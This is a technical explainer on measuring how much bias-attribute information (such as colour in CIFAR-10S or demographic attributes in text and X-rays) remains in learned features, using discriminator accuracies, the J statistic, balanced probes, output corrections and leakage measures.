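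The upper limit comes from the total variation distance, not from the J of any particular discriminator. In the noisy bias feature example, the distance is 0.68. The discriminator that uses only this feature has an accuracy of 84.1% on both kinds of sample, so its J equals the distance. The discriminator that also uses the class has accuracies of 99.3% and 31.8%, which give a J of only 0.31.

### Reading the two accuracies together

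The table compares several possible results for a discriminator. The percentages and values of J are calculated, not measured, and each pair of accuracies applies to every class.

| Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Overall, 95% of samples aligned | Overall, balanced test set | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 77% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
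| 99% | 32% | 96% | 66% | 0.31 |
| 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.68 |

A discriminator with 50% accuracy on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples may be guessing, while one with 99% on aligned and 32% on conflicting samples must have access to bias information. Conflicting accuracy alone would wrongly rank the first above the second. Overall accuracy on skewed data is also misleading, because it is almost the same for a discriminator with 100% and 0% as for one with 99% and 32%. On a balanced test set, overall accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, where J is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, so it carries the same information as J.

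Conflicting accuracy works well by itself when aligned accuracy is close to 100%, because J equals c − (1 − a) and is then nearly the same as c. Kurmi and colleagues describe the aligned accuracy as high for the ordinary classifier, so their use of conflicting accuracy alone is reasonable there. It becomes unreliable if aligned accuracy falls, as it did when they trained the features adversarially. If a discriminator's aligned accuracy fell from 100% to 60% and its conflicting accuracy rose from 0% to 40%, the rise would look like an increase in encoded bias, but J would still be 0. The discriminator might only have become worse at recognising the class.

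A discriminator can be perfectly accurate on conflicting samples without using the features at all. If it always predicts "greyscale", it classifies every greyscale horse correctly and every colour horse incorrectly, so J is 0. Training on skewed data makes this unlikely for horses, but the claim in step 4 is strictly true only if it also accounts for the aligned accuracy.

The sum a + c shows whether the discriminator has bias information, while the gap a − c suggests how much it relies on the class. If a discriminator responds to colour in the same way in every class, its aligned and conflicting accuracies are equal on the CIFAR-10S test set, because colour is typical of five classes and greyscale of the other five. The gap that Kurmi and colleagues observed therefore supports their claim that the discriminator used the class, although part of the gap could arise if the features show colour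 less clearly in conflicting images.

Researchers usually report one aligned and one conflicting accuracy for all classes together. The sum rule still holds for these averages if the aligned and conflicting samples have the same class proportions. The CIFAR-10S test set meets this condition because it contains both versions of every photograph.

Without it, the averages can be badly wrong. Suppose that 90% of the aligned test images are horses, all in colour, and 90% of the conflicting ones are deer, also all in colour. A discriminator that always predicts "colour" is then 90% accurate on both sets. This gives a J of 0.80, although the discriminator ignores its input. Calculating J for each class and then averaging avoids the error. On CelebA, where the groups have unequal sizes, Nam and colleagues similarly calculated the classifier's accuracy for every combination of class and bias attribute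 and gave each combination equal weight.

J must be measured on images that are new to the discriminator, since it could memorise the colours of its training images. J must also exceed zero by more than sampling error. If the images are independent, a 95% confidence interval for J extends at most about 0.014 on either side with 10,000 aligned and 10,000 conflicting images. A test set of 10,000 images with a skew of 0.95 contains only 500 conflicting ones, and the interval can extend 0.045 on either side.

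### Attributes with more than two values

Some bias attributes have many values, such as the ten colours of Colored MNIST. For an attribute with K values, a class-only discriminator predicts value k for a share q_k of the samples in a given class, whatever their true value. Its accuracy on the samples in that class whose true value is k is therefore q_k, and the K accuracies add up to 1.

One of these is the aligned accuracy, a. If the conflicting samples are spread evenly over the other K − 1 values, the conflicting accuracy, c, is the average of the remaining accuracies. This gives

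a + (K − 1)·c = 1

With K = 2, this is the sum rule. Colored MNIST satisfies the condition on the conflicting samples, because Nam and colleagues gave each digit's nine atypical colours equal shares. At a skew of 0.95, each accounts for about 0.56% of the digit's training images. A class-only discriminator could have an accuracy of 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones, 55% and 5%, or 10% and 10%.

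An accuracy of 90% on aligned samples and 5% on conflicting samples would give 0.90 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.35. This would prove that the features contain within-class colour information, even though 5% is half of what random guessing would achieve. With many attribute values, even a small conflicting accuracy can be strong evidence if aligned accuracy is high.

The excess over 1 has a bound like the one for J. Let P_k be the distribution of the features for samples with value k, P_t the distribution for the typical value, and S_k the set of feature vectors for which the discriminator answers k. The probabilities P_t(S_k) add up to 1, so

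a + (K − 1)·c − 1 = Σ_k [P_k(S_k) − P_t(S_k)] ≤ Σ_{k≠t} TV(P_k, P_t)

Dividing by K − 1 gives a lower limit on the average distance between the features of a non-typical value and those of the typical one. For accuracies of 90% and 5%, this limit is 0.35/9, or about 0.04.

The formula can give a false positive if the conflicting samples are unevenly spread across colours. For example, suppose there are three colours and all the conflicting samples of a class are green. A discriminator that answers "green" for half of the class and the typical colour for the other half, regardless of the actual colour, is 50% accurate on both aligned and conflicting samples. The formula gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, although the answers are unrelated to the colour. Adding up the separate accuracies for each colour avoids this, but requires test samples of every colour.

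A result of exactly 1 is also less informative with three values than with two. With two, it means that J = 0 and the discriminator's answers are unrelated to the attribute within the class. With three, a discriminator could always recognise red but always swap green and blue. Its accuracies would be 100%, 0% and 0%, which add up to 1, yet its answers would reveal the colour completely.

According to *Mathematical Characterization of Better-than-Random Multiclass Models* (Foulle, 2025), when a model chooses among more than two options, models with no skill form only a small part of the boundary between better-than-random and bad models. With three options, bad models occupy 90% of the space of possible error rates, compared with 50% for two. A sum above 1 is still valid evidence of bias information, but a sum of 1 or less does not show that the discriminator has no skill.

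### Why scores fall below chance

A discriminator's accuracy on bias-conflicting samples can fall well below the 50% expected from guessing between two colours at random, without this being an error. Kurmi and colleagues explain that as their adversarially trained features lose bias information, the discriminator relies more on the class, which leads it to predict the wrong colour on conflicting samples.

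The sum rule also implies that a class-only discriminator with an aligned accuracy of a has a conflicting accuracy of 1 − a, which is below 50% whenever a is above 50%. On data with a skew of 0.95, a class-only discriminator does best by always predicting the typical colour, which gives a conflicting accuracy of 0%. The right baseline is therefore 1 − a rather than 50%. The discriminator with an aligned accuracy of 99.3% and a conflicting accuracy of 31.8% is below chance on conflicting samples, but far above its baseline of 0.7%.

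A class-only discriminator can be wrong on every bias-conflicting sample, but reversing its answers would not make it more informative. Collot and colleagues note that reversal can correct a negative J, but a discriminator with accuracies of 100% and 0% has a J of 0. Reversing all of its answers swaps the two accuracies and leaves J at 0. Reversing only the wrong answers would require knowing which horses were greyscale, and this cannot be determined from the discriminator's answers.

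Classifiers trained on biased data show a similar pattern, with the roles of class and bias attribute exchanged. Nam and colleagues tested several methods on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each kind of object usually appears with one type of corruption, such as fog or snow. At a skew of 0.995, a classifier trained with HEX, a method meant to reduce reliance on texture, scored 6.38% on conflicting samples, below the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes. It scored 15.39% on the balanced test set, where one image in ten is aligned, which implies an accuracy of about 96.5% on aligned images.

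By the same reasoning as for a discriminator, a classifier that responded only to the corruption would satisfy a + 9c = 1. Here the sum is about 1.54, so the classifier used some information about the object despite scoring below chance on conflicting samples. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports the same combination of very high aligned accuracy and often below-chance conflicting accuracy for classifiers trained without any conflicting samples.

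Language models have produced below-chance scores for a similar reason. In the worked examples that begin *Hindsight Neglect*, a task described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), bets with a positive expected value always won and bets with a negative one always lost. This pattern did not hold in the questions that followed. Smaller models answered roughly at random, while larger ones picked up the pattern and were consistently wrong.

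What a low score implies about bias depends on which network has it. A classifier that scores below chance on greyscale horses has probably relied on colour, which debiasing should prevent. A discriminator that scores below chance on them has relied on the fact that they are horses, and its low score alone does not show whether the features also encode colour.

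## When the measure misleads

Kurmi and colleagues trained features on CIFAR-10S with GBA, their debiasing method, and the discriminator's accuracy on bias-conflicting samples was close to zero. They took this as a sign that GBA had removed the bias. But even an ideal discriminator may get almost every conflicting sample wrong when the features contain a good deal of colour information, and a poor discriminator may miss information that is easy to find.

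### How much bias a low score can hide

The earlier example of a noisy bias feature can be worked out for a feature of any strength. Suppose again that the class features reveal the class exactly. The bias feature b is normally distributed with variance 1, around μ for colour images and −μ for greyscale ones, so a larger μ makes the colour easier to read. For an image from a mostly-colour class, the log-odds of colour are

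log [κ / (1 − κ)] + 2μb

The ideal discriminator answers "colour" when this is positive, which happens when b is above −c/μ, with c = ½ log [κ / (1 − κ)]. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then

aligned accuracy = Φ(μ + c/μ)

conflicting accuracy = Φ(μ − c/μ)

The accuracies are the same for the mostly-greyscale classes by symmetry. A balanced discriminator, trained on data where class and colour are uncorrelated, has c = 0 and is right with probability Φ(μ) on both kinds of sample. The table shows results for a skew of 0.95, where c = 1.47.

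| μ | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy | Overall, 95% of samples aligned | Balanced discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.7% | 95.0% | 69% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 32% | 96.0% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 99.3% | 70% | 97.9% | 93% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 90% | 99.2% | 98% |

At μ = 0.5, the discriminator is right on only 0.7% of conflicting samples, although a balanced discriminator could identify the colour from the same features 69% of the time. The ideal discriminator calls a horse greyscale only when b is below −2.94. Greyscale horses average −0.5, and fewer than 1% fall that low.

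Conflicting accuracy reaches 50% when μ equals the square root of c, or 1.21. A balanced discriminator would be right 89% of the time at that point, so scores below 50% cover features ranging from those with no colour information to those that reveal the colour almost that often. The scale is also uneven. Raising μ from 0 (no colour information) to 0.5 increases conflicting accuracy by less than one point, while raising it from 1 to 2 increases it by 58 points.

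Adding the aligned accuracy helps only a little. At μ = 0.5, J is 0.007, while the total variation distance between the features of colour and greyscale horses is 0.38. J therefore barely reflects how much colour information is present.

### Scores at different skews

The class term grows with the skew, so the same features produce different scores on different training data. With μ fixed at 1, a balanced discriminator is always right 84% of the time, but the ideal discriminator for each skew has these accuracies:

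| Skew of the discriminator's training data | Aligned accuracy | Conflicting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 99.95% | 10% |

Comparing conflicting accuracies across skews can rank two models in the wrong order. Features with μ = 0.8 give a conflicting accuracy of 47% at a skew of 0.8, and features with μ = 1.2 give 24% at a skew of 0.99. The second set has the lower score but more colour information, since balanced discriminators would reach 79% on the first set and 88% on the second. Kurmi and colleagues tested their method on Colored MNIST at skews of 0.95 and 0.98, and a discriminator's conflicting accuracies at those two skews would not be comparable, even for equally biased features.

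At a fixed skew, the ideal discriminator's conflicting accuracy rises with μ, so it ranks models correctly as long as their features reveal the class equally well. Debiasing can break that condition. Suppose μ stays at 1 and the skew at 0.95, but adversarial training damages the class features so that they distinguish the mostly-colour classes from the mostly-greyscale ones only 80% of the time. The ideal discriminator's conflicting accuracy then rises from 32% to 71%, and its aligned accuracy falls from 99% to 89%, although the bias feature is unchanged.

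Experimental evidence indicates that the skew distorts probe scores. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, treating one of each pair as the class and the other as the attribute to hide. They took features from four general-purpose vision models and applied LEACE. This method gives the features the same average for both values of the hidden attribute, so linear probes cannot recover the attribute from the data used to fit LEACE. They then compared probes' success across all images with their success among images of the same class. The more strongly class and attribute were associated, the more the two results differed.

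He and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random sample with the attribute than to a random sample without it. Chance is 0.5. They also calculated that the highest AUROC possible from the class alone is ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two attribute groups in how common the class is. If the mostly-colour classes of CIFAR-10S are treated as a single class, β is 0.90 and this ceiling is 0.95. A score above the ceiling proves that the features contain within-class bias information, but a score at or below it does not rule this out.

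### Few conflicting samples

A high skew also leaves few samples on which to measure conflicting accuracy. If a researcher sets aside 2,000 training images of CIFAR-10S for validation, only about 100 of them will be conflicting. Suppose that the discriminator gets all 100 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its true conflicting accuracy then runs from 0 to 3.6%, the value p at which 100 errors in a row would have a probability of 2.5%:

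(1 − p)^100 = 0.025

In the Gaussian example at a skew of 0.95, an accuracy of 3.6% on bias-conflicting samples corresponds to μ = 0.61, at which a balanced discriminator would be right 73% of the time. A score of zero on 100 bias-conflicting images is therefore compatible with a fair amount of colour information.

More images help less than one might expect. The CIFAR-10S test set contains 10,000 conflicting images, and if a discriminator got all of them wrong, the upper confidence limit on its accuracy would be 0.037%. That limit still corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 65%, because weak bias features rarely outweigh the class term.

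### Discriminators that miss what is there

These calculations assume that the discriminator makes the best possible use of the features. Real discriminators can fall short because they are too simple or have not trained for long enough, and in adversarial training also because the features keep changing. Suppose a discriminator has learned that a feature is 1 for colour images and −1 for greyscale ones. If the feature extractor swaps the two values, the discriminator is wrong about every image, although the feature still distinguishes the two kinds of image as clearly as before. A new discriminator, trained on the frozen features after the main training, would learn the swapped values.

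Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much difference this makes. They trained networks to predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative or whether it had mentioned another user. The positive and negative labels came from emojis, which the researchers removed from the text. The attributes to hide were the tweet's author's race, gender and age, each with two values. For race, they used labels inferred from the author's location and wording. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets, with equal numbers for every combination of task label and attribute, so the task label gave no information about the attribute and chance accuracy was 50%.

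Each network was trained by gradient reversal against an adversary with one hidden layer. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, as if the features no longer contained the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the features and trained a fresh discriminator, which they called an attacker. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development data. For sentiment and race, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary had an accuracy of 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%. The other combinations gave similar results:

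| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Lead over the adversary, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 5.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 9.2 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 8.0 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 6.9 |

The lead for sentiment and race is 5.0 points rather than 7.0, apparently because Elazar and Goldberg treated 49% accuracy as equivalent to 51%. When the two values are equally common, reversing every answer turns 49% accuracy into 51%.

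Adversarial training removed some of the information, but less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. Attackers also recovered the attributes from tweets the networks had trained on, so overfitting did not explain the difference. Elazar and Goldberg found some evidence that rare words were partly responsible. Such words may strongly indicate one group but appear too rarely for training to change how the network represents them.

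Strengthening the adversary with larger hidden layers or higher values of λ helped in some cases, but no setting worked best everywhere. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. On unbalanced data, where 80% of each sentiment class came from one racial group, larger adversaries left more information about race in the features than the standard one did.

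Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the experiments on gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), and questioned how far these findings apply beyond the original tweets. On tweets by people who were not in the training data, the attackers were right 53.7% of the time for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, most results were indistinguishable from chance. The largest exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

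Attackers trained on features from networks without adversarial training also failed to transfer to new texts, so adversarial training cannot explain the failure. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had mostly relied on correlations specific to one sample of data. This weakens the original evidence for gender and age, though the follow-up did not cover race. The transfer tests used attackers trained on the original tweets, and attackers trained on the new texts might have found other signs of gender or age in the same features.

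More recent work on medical images found that much more information remained. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, using gradient reversal to hide the patient's sex. They tried eight adversary strengths, with five random starting points each. Newly trained probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 after ordinary training. The probes did about as well among patients with the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis cannot explain this result.

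The type of probe also matters. In a smaller exploratory test, Parikh and colleagues applied LEACE to features they had first transformed nonlinearly. Linear probes then performed close to chance, but nonlinear ones recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also report that existing methods for removing an attribute remain vulnerable to nonlinear probes. When Parikh and colleagues tested Obliviator, the method introduced in that paper, it reduced the AUROC for sex to 0.50 to 0.51, but the AUROC for the diagnosis also fell, from 0.84 to about 0.75. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), adversarial methods are often unstable and leave some of the attribute behind.

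Kurmi and colleagues do not specify whether they tested their adversarially trained features with the adversary itself or with a newly trained discriminator. If they used the adversary, its accuracy may have dropped partly because the features changed faster than it could learn.

### Different features with the same accuracy

A fresh discriminator can still mislead, because two sets of features can give the same accuracy when only one of them contains bias information. Kumar and colleagues proved this for a simple form of adversarial training. As in their lemma on linear probes, the representation is frozen and has separate class and bias features. An added linear layer combines these into new features, which go to a linear classifier and a linear discriminator. Adversarial training adjusts the added layer, which would ideally discard the bias features.

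In Theorem 3.3 of their paper, Kumar and colleagues assume that the bias features alone can predict the bias attribute perfectly and that the class features alone can predict the class perfectly. They also assume that the bias features predict the class on the margin points of the clean classifier, which uses only the class features. They prove that, under these assumptions, there is another layer that keeps some of the bias features, gives the classifier a larger margin, and leaves the discriminator's accuracy exactly the same.

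A small example shows how this can happen. Each sample has a class feature followed by a bias feature. The table lists the samples of one class, and the other class has the same samples with both signs reversed. The clean layer outputs the class feature, and the mixed layer outputs 0.96 times the class feature plus 0.28 times the bias feature.

| Sample | Type | Output of the clean layer | Output of the mixed layer |
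|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | aligned | 1 | 1.24 |
| (2, 1) | aligned | 2 | 2.20 |
| (3, 1) | aligned | 3 | 3.16 |
| (2, −1) | conflicting | 2 | 1.64 |

The sign of the output gives the correct class for every sample with either layer. The margin is 1 with the clean layer and 1.24 with the mixed one, so training a classifier to maximise its margin would favour the mixed layer. A linear discriminator without a constant term can also use only the sign. With both layers, it is right on the three aligned samples and wrong on the conflicting one, so its accuracy is 75%, equal to the skew, its conflicting accuracy is 0%, and its J is 0. Yet the mixed layer encodes the bias attribute, because its outputs are 2.20 and 1.64 for two samples that both have a class feature of 2.

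The second part of the theorem says that adversarial training would favour features that still contain the bias, under two further assumptions. First, the class and the bias attribute must agree on the clean classifier's margin points. Second, the bias features must predict the class on these points more strongly than they predict the bias attribute on the discriminator's margin points. The mixed layer then has a lower total loss than the clean one, even after subtracting the discriminator's loss.

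These results apply to linear discriminators and a frozen representation. A discriminator that used the size of the output as well as its sign might distinguish the two layers in the example. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without these restrictions. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to recognise contradictions in MultiNLI, with an adversary trained to detect negation words. They repeated this with different strengths of correlation between contradiction and negation.

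After adversarial training, the probe's accuracy stopped near κ instead of falling to 50%. A class-only discriminator would also score κ, so this result does not show whether the training had removed negation. To find out, Kumar and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on conflicting samples with that of a classifier trained on data where negation never varied. The adversarially trained classifier did worse, so it still relied on negation, though less than a classifier with ordinary training. Its features must therefore still have encoded negation.

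The Gaussian example produces the same plateau. At a skew of 0.95 and μ = 0.5, the discriminator has an overall accuracy of 95.01%, compared with 95% for a perfect class-only discriminator. No realistic test set could distinguish these accuracies, even though a balanced discriminator would reach 69% on one set of features and 50% on the other.

Probes can also fail to predict the attribute across the whole population but still predict it within each class. Parikh and colleagues found this in Dutch census data, where the task was to predict whether a person had a high-level occupation and the attribute was sex. After they removed some of the women with such occupations, 62% of the men and 20% of the women in the training data had one. They then made the features' overall distribution nearly the same for men and women. The best probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance.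 Among people with the same occupation level, it was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 before the treatment.

Matching the groups overall can separate them within a class. Suppose a yes-or-no feature must be "yes" for 41% of each sex. It could be "yes" for every woman with a high-level occupation, but to reach 41% it must also be "yes" for 26% of the other women. Among men, 62% have a high-level occupation, so the feature can be "yes" for at most 66% of the men in that class. Knowing the feature then doesn't help predict sex in the population as a whole, but within the high-level class every woman has a "yes" and at least a third of the men have a "no".

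He and colleagues found a similar pattern in hospital X-rays. The class was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat that condition. After LEACE, probes did worse at detecting the tube across all patients than a guess based on the diagnosis. But probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, so a hospital that checked only the result across all patients might have mistakenly considered the features safe to share.

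### A discriminator that gives the opposite answer

Conflicting accuracy can also be high when the features contain no bias information. For example, a discriminator could recognise the class and always predict the colour that is not typical of it, giving "greyscale" for every horse and "colour" for every deer. It would be right on all conflicting samples and wrong on all aligned ones, so J would be 0.

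Ordinary training on skewed data would not produce such a discriminator, since the discriminator would be wrong on most training samples. It can arise during adversarial training in the same way as the swapped colour feature. For example, the discriminator might answer "colour" when a certain class feature is positive. If the extractor reverses the sign of that feature and the classifier adapts, the discriminator will give the opposite answer for every class until it learns the change. Training a fresh discriminator avoids this problem.

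Training the discriminator on a different dataset from the main classifier can have a similar effect. "Aligned" and "conflicting" refer to the classifier's training data, but in the discriminator's training data, most horses might be greyscale and most deer in colour. In the Gaussian example with μ = 1, reversing the correlation in this way raises the conflicting accuracy from 32% to 99% and lowers the aligned accuracy from 99% to 32%, although the features and J stay the same.

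Some of Elazar and Goldberg's attackers also scored below chance. With λ = 2, the gender attacker was 42.8% accurate, which they treated as being as informative as 57.2%. This is reasonable for their balanced data, where reversing the predictions makes the discriminator better than chance at predicting gender. Reversal would not help with a discriminator that predicts the untypical colour, because J would stay at 0.

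## Measures that control for the class

The class can mislead a discriminator only if it predicts the bias attribute in the discriminator's own training data. Researchers can choose those data, because a new discriminator can be trained on different images from the classifier whose features it takes as input. If only skewed data are available, researchers can correct the discriminator's output or compare it with a suitable baseline.

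### Balanced and within-class discriminators

A balanced discriminator is trained on frozen features from equal numbers of samples of every combination of class and bias attribute. The measure is its accuracy on new samples with the same balance. The class term, log [κ / (1 − κ)], is then 0, so recognising a horse doesn't help to predict its colour. Features that encode only the class give an accuracy of 50%. In the Gaussian example, accuracy rises from 69% at μ = 0.5 to 98% at μ = 2, so weak bias features also raise accuracy above 50%.

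The main drawback of a balanced subset is its size. CIFAR-10S has only 250 conflicting training images per class, so the subset contains 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Showing the discriminator each conflicting image 19 times would balance the data without discarding any, but the copies contain no new information. Wang and colleagues warn that such oversampling makes overfitting likely. In their tests on the main classifier, it raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10S from 88.5% to 89.1%. This gain depended on random crops and flips that made the copies differ, and without them accuracy was 79.2%. In a version of the dataset where ImageNet pictures replaced the greyscale images, oversampling lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6% because the classifier overfitted to the few ImageNet pictures in the classes where they were rare.

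Colour is an unusually easy attribute to balance because anyone can convert a colour photograph to greyscale and use both versions, but there is no equally exact way to change a person's gender in a photograph.

After balancing, the class no longer predicts the bias attribute, but the geometry of the features can still lead a discriminator to use the class. In the earlier four-sample example, half of the samples were conflicting, and the maximum-margin probe still used the class feature. Whitening corrects only the part of this problem that comes from the scale of the features. A stricter remedy is to train a separate discriminator for each class, such as one on horses alone, so that the class is constant and cannot help.

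The horse class in CIFAR-10S has 4,750 colour images and 250 greyscale ones, so a within-class discriminator could reach 95% accuracy by always answering "colour". Balancing the images within the class avoids this problem, as does using AUROC, which depends only on how the discriminator ranks the images. In the Gaussian example, the within-class AUROC is Φ(√2·μ), or 0.76 at μ = 0.5 and 0.92 at μ = 1.

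The ideal discriminator trained on all classes at a skew of 0.95 has the same within-class AUROC, because the class term shifts every horse's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. At μ = 0.5, this discriminator is right on only 0.7% of conflicting samples, yet its scores rank a random colour horse above a random greyscale one 76% of the time. Researchers who have kept a discriminator's raw scores can therefore recover information that is missing from its yes-or-no answers. A real discriminator may have learned the bias feature poorly, and its ranking will then be poor too.

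Training a separate discriminator within each class leaves few samples for each one. A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its final layer, and a linear boundary in 512 dimensions can separate almost any 500 images, whatever their labels. A discriminator trained on 250 colour and 250 greyscale horses therefore needs a penalty on large weights or another guard against overfitting, and its accuracy on new images may underestimate what the features contain. If the best possible discriminator did no better than chance within every class, the features and the bias attribute would be independent given the class. This condition can also serve as a training target.

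A balanced test set makes it easier to compare networks trained at different skews. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) used one to test how well a linear probe could predict a sensitive attribute from a network's final features. The probe's AUROC was high throughout, but it fell as the networks' training data included more conflicting samples, though hardly at all on CelebA. The AUROC was similar for networks trained on balanced and biased data, so balancing the classifier's training data did not remove the attribute from its features.

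### Correcting the output for the training correlation

Instead of discarding samples, one can train on skewed data and remove the effect of the correlation from the output. Wang and colleagues used such a correction for their main classifier. They trained a network with 20 outputs, one for each combination of class y and colour d in CIFAR-10S, and adjusted its output for an image x with the formula

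P_te(y, d | x) ∝ P_tr(y, d | x) · P_te(y, d) / P_tr(y, d)

The subscripts stand for training and test data. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the two datasets differ only in how often each combination of class and colour occurs. On a balanced test set, P_te(y, d) is the same for all 20 combinations, so the correction divides each output by its combination's share of the training data.

Wang and colleagues then added the two corrected outputs for each class and chose the class with the highest sum. The accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 87.3% without the correction. For a discriminator, one would add the corrected outputs for each colour instead.

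Suppose the network receives a greyscale horse and gives "colour horse" a probability of 0.80 and "greyscale horse" a probability of 0.20. Colour horses make up 9.5% of the training data and greyscale horses 0.5%. Dividing gives

0.80 / 0.095 = 8.4 for colour

0.20 / 0.005 = 40 for greyscale

Rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives a probability of greyscale of 40 / 48.4, or 83%. The uncorrected discriminator would have predicted colour, but the corrected one predicts greyscale, which is right. In log-odds, the correction subtracts the class term of 2.94 from an output of 1.39.

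The correction also works when the class is uncertain. Suppose the features carry no colour information and suggest a horse with probability 0.6 and a deer with probability 0.4. At a skew of 0.95, the ideal outputs are 0.57 for a colour horse, 0.03 for a greyscale horse, 0.02 for a colour deer and 0.38 for a greyscale deer. The uncorrected probability of colour is 0.59, which comes entirely from the class. Dividing each output by its group's share of the training data gives 6, 6, 4 and 4, so the corrected probability of colour is 0.5.

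In the Gaussian example with μ = 1, the correction raises the ideal discriminator's accuracy on bias-conflicting samples from 32% to 84%, the same as a balanced discriminator's. The corrected accuracy is still 84% if adversarial training has damaged the class features, although that damage alone raises the uncorrected accuracy to 71%.

The correction depends on the outputs being accurate probabilities, and neural networks are often overconfident. If the network in the horse example had given "colour horse" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.80, the corrected probability of greyscale would be only 16%, and the answer would still be wrong. Recalibrating the outputs on held-out images can reduce this problem, but those images must include enough conflicting ones. The correction also cannot recover information that the discriminator never learned to use.

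### Comparison with a clean probe

Kumar and colleagues proposed a score for how much a probe relies on the class. It compares the probe with a clean one, trained on samples of a single class so that it cannot learn to use the class:

spuriousness score = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

The minority samples are the bias-conflicting ones. Acc is the accuracy of the probe under test, and Acc* is that of the clean probe. The score is 0 if the two probes are equally accurate and 1 if the probe under test gets every bias-conflicting sample wrong.

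They first defined the score for main classifiers, where the clean version is trained on samples with a single value of the bias attribute. They checked it on their synthetic text data, where they could change a sentence's length and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. The score's correlation with this direct measurement was 0.83 in one version of the experiment and 0.95 in another. This check did not cover the version of the score for probes.

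The table shows the score for the Gaussian example at a skew of 0.95, with an ideal discriminator and an ideal clean discriminator trained on equal numbers of colour and greyscale images.

| Colour information in the features | Conflicting accuracy | Conflicting accuracy, clean discriminator | Spuriousness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (μ = 0) | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Weak (μ = 0.5) | 0.7% | 69% | 0.99 |
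| Moderate (μ = 1) | 32% | 84% | 0.62 |
| Strong (μ = 2) | 90% | 98% | 0.08 |

Kumar and colleagues attribute low accuracy on bias-conflicting samples to a fault in the probe, which has used the class instead of the attribute it was supposed to detect. Kurmi and colleagues instead take it as a sign that the features are free of bias, because a discriminator that could detect the colour would not have relied on the class.

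The first interpretation concerns the discriminator and the second concerns the features, so both can be right. If the features contain no colour information, the discriminator relies entirely on the class and the features are unbiased. If they contain weak colour information, the discriminator relies on the class almost as much, but the features are biased. The spuriousness score is about 1 in both cases, and only the accuracy of the clean discriminator differs, at 50% with no colour information and 69% with weak colour information. Kurmi and colleagues found near-zero conflicting accuracy for features trained with GBA, which is compatible with either case.

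Low discriminator accuracy on bias-conflicting samples means that the features encode little bias if a discriminator trained on clean or balanced data also fails to predict the bias attribute. When two sets of features are compared at the same skew, lower accuracy can also mean less encoded bias, if both sets reveal the class equally well and both discriminators are well trained.

The spuriousness score has two weaknesses. First, the clean probe is trained on one class, but the minority samples come from all classes. If colour affects the features of horses and trucks differently, a clean probe trained on horses will do worse on trucks, which makes the probe under test look better than it is. Second, the score uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the difference. At μ = 1, a discriminator trained on data with the opposite correlation would score 99% on conflicting samples,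 compared with 84% for the clean probe. Its spuriousness score would be 0.18, the same as for a discriminator that scored about 69%.

### What the labels alone reveal

Another approach measures whether a network reveals more about the bias attribute than the class already does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one that created CIFAR-10S, developed it in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* to study gender in two image collections, COCO and imSitu. The task was to name the objects in each COCO picture and the activity in each imSitu picture.

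One attacker predicts the gender of the person in the image from the correct labels alone, and its accuracy is the dataset leakage. A second attacker predicts gender from the trained network's outputs, and its accuracy is the model leakage. Both are trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Model leakage and dataset leakage are not directly comparable, because the network's mistakes obscure the information in the labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, and measured the dataset leakage again. They defined bias amplification as model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage.

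The same adjustment would matter for CIFAR-10S. With a skew of 0.95, an attacker can guess the colour from the correct class 95% of the time. If a classifier labelled 90% of images correctly and spread its mistakes evenly over the other classes, an attacker could guess the colour from the predicted class only 90% of the time. An attacker that reached 93% using the classifier's output would show that the output contains more colour information than the classifier's accuracy can explain, even though 93% is below the 95% possible with the correct labels.

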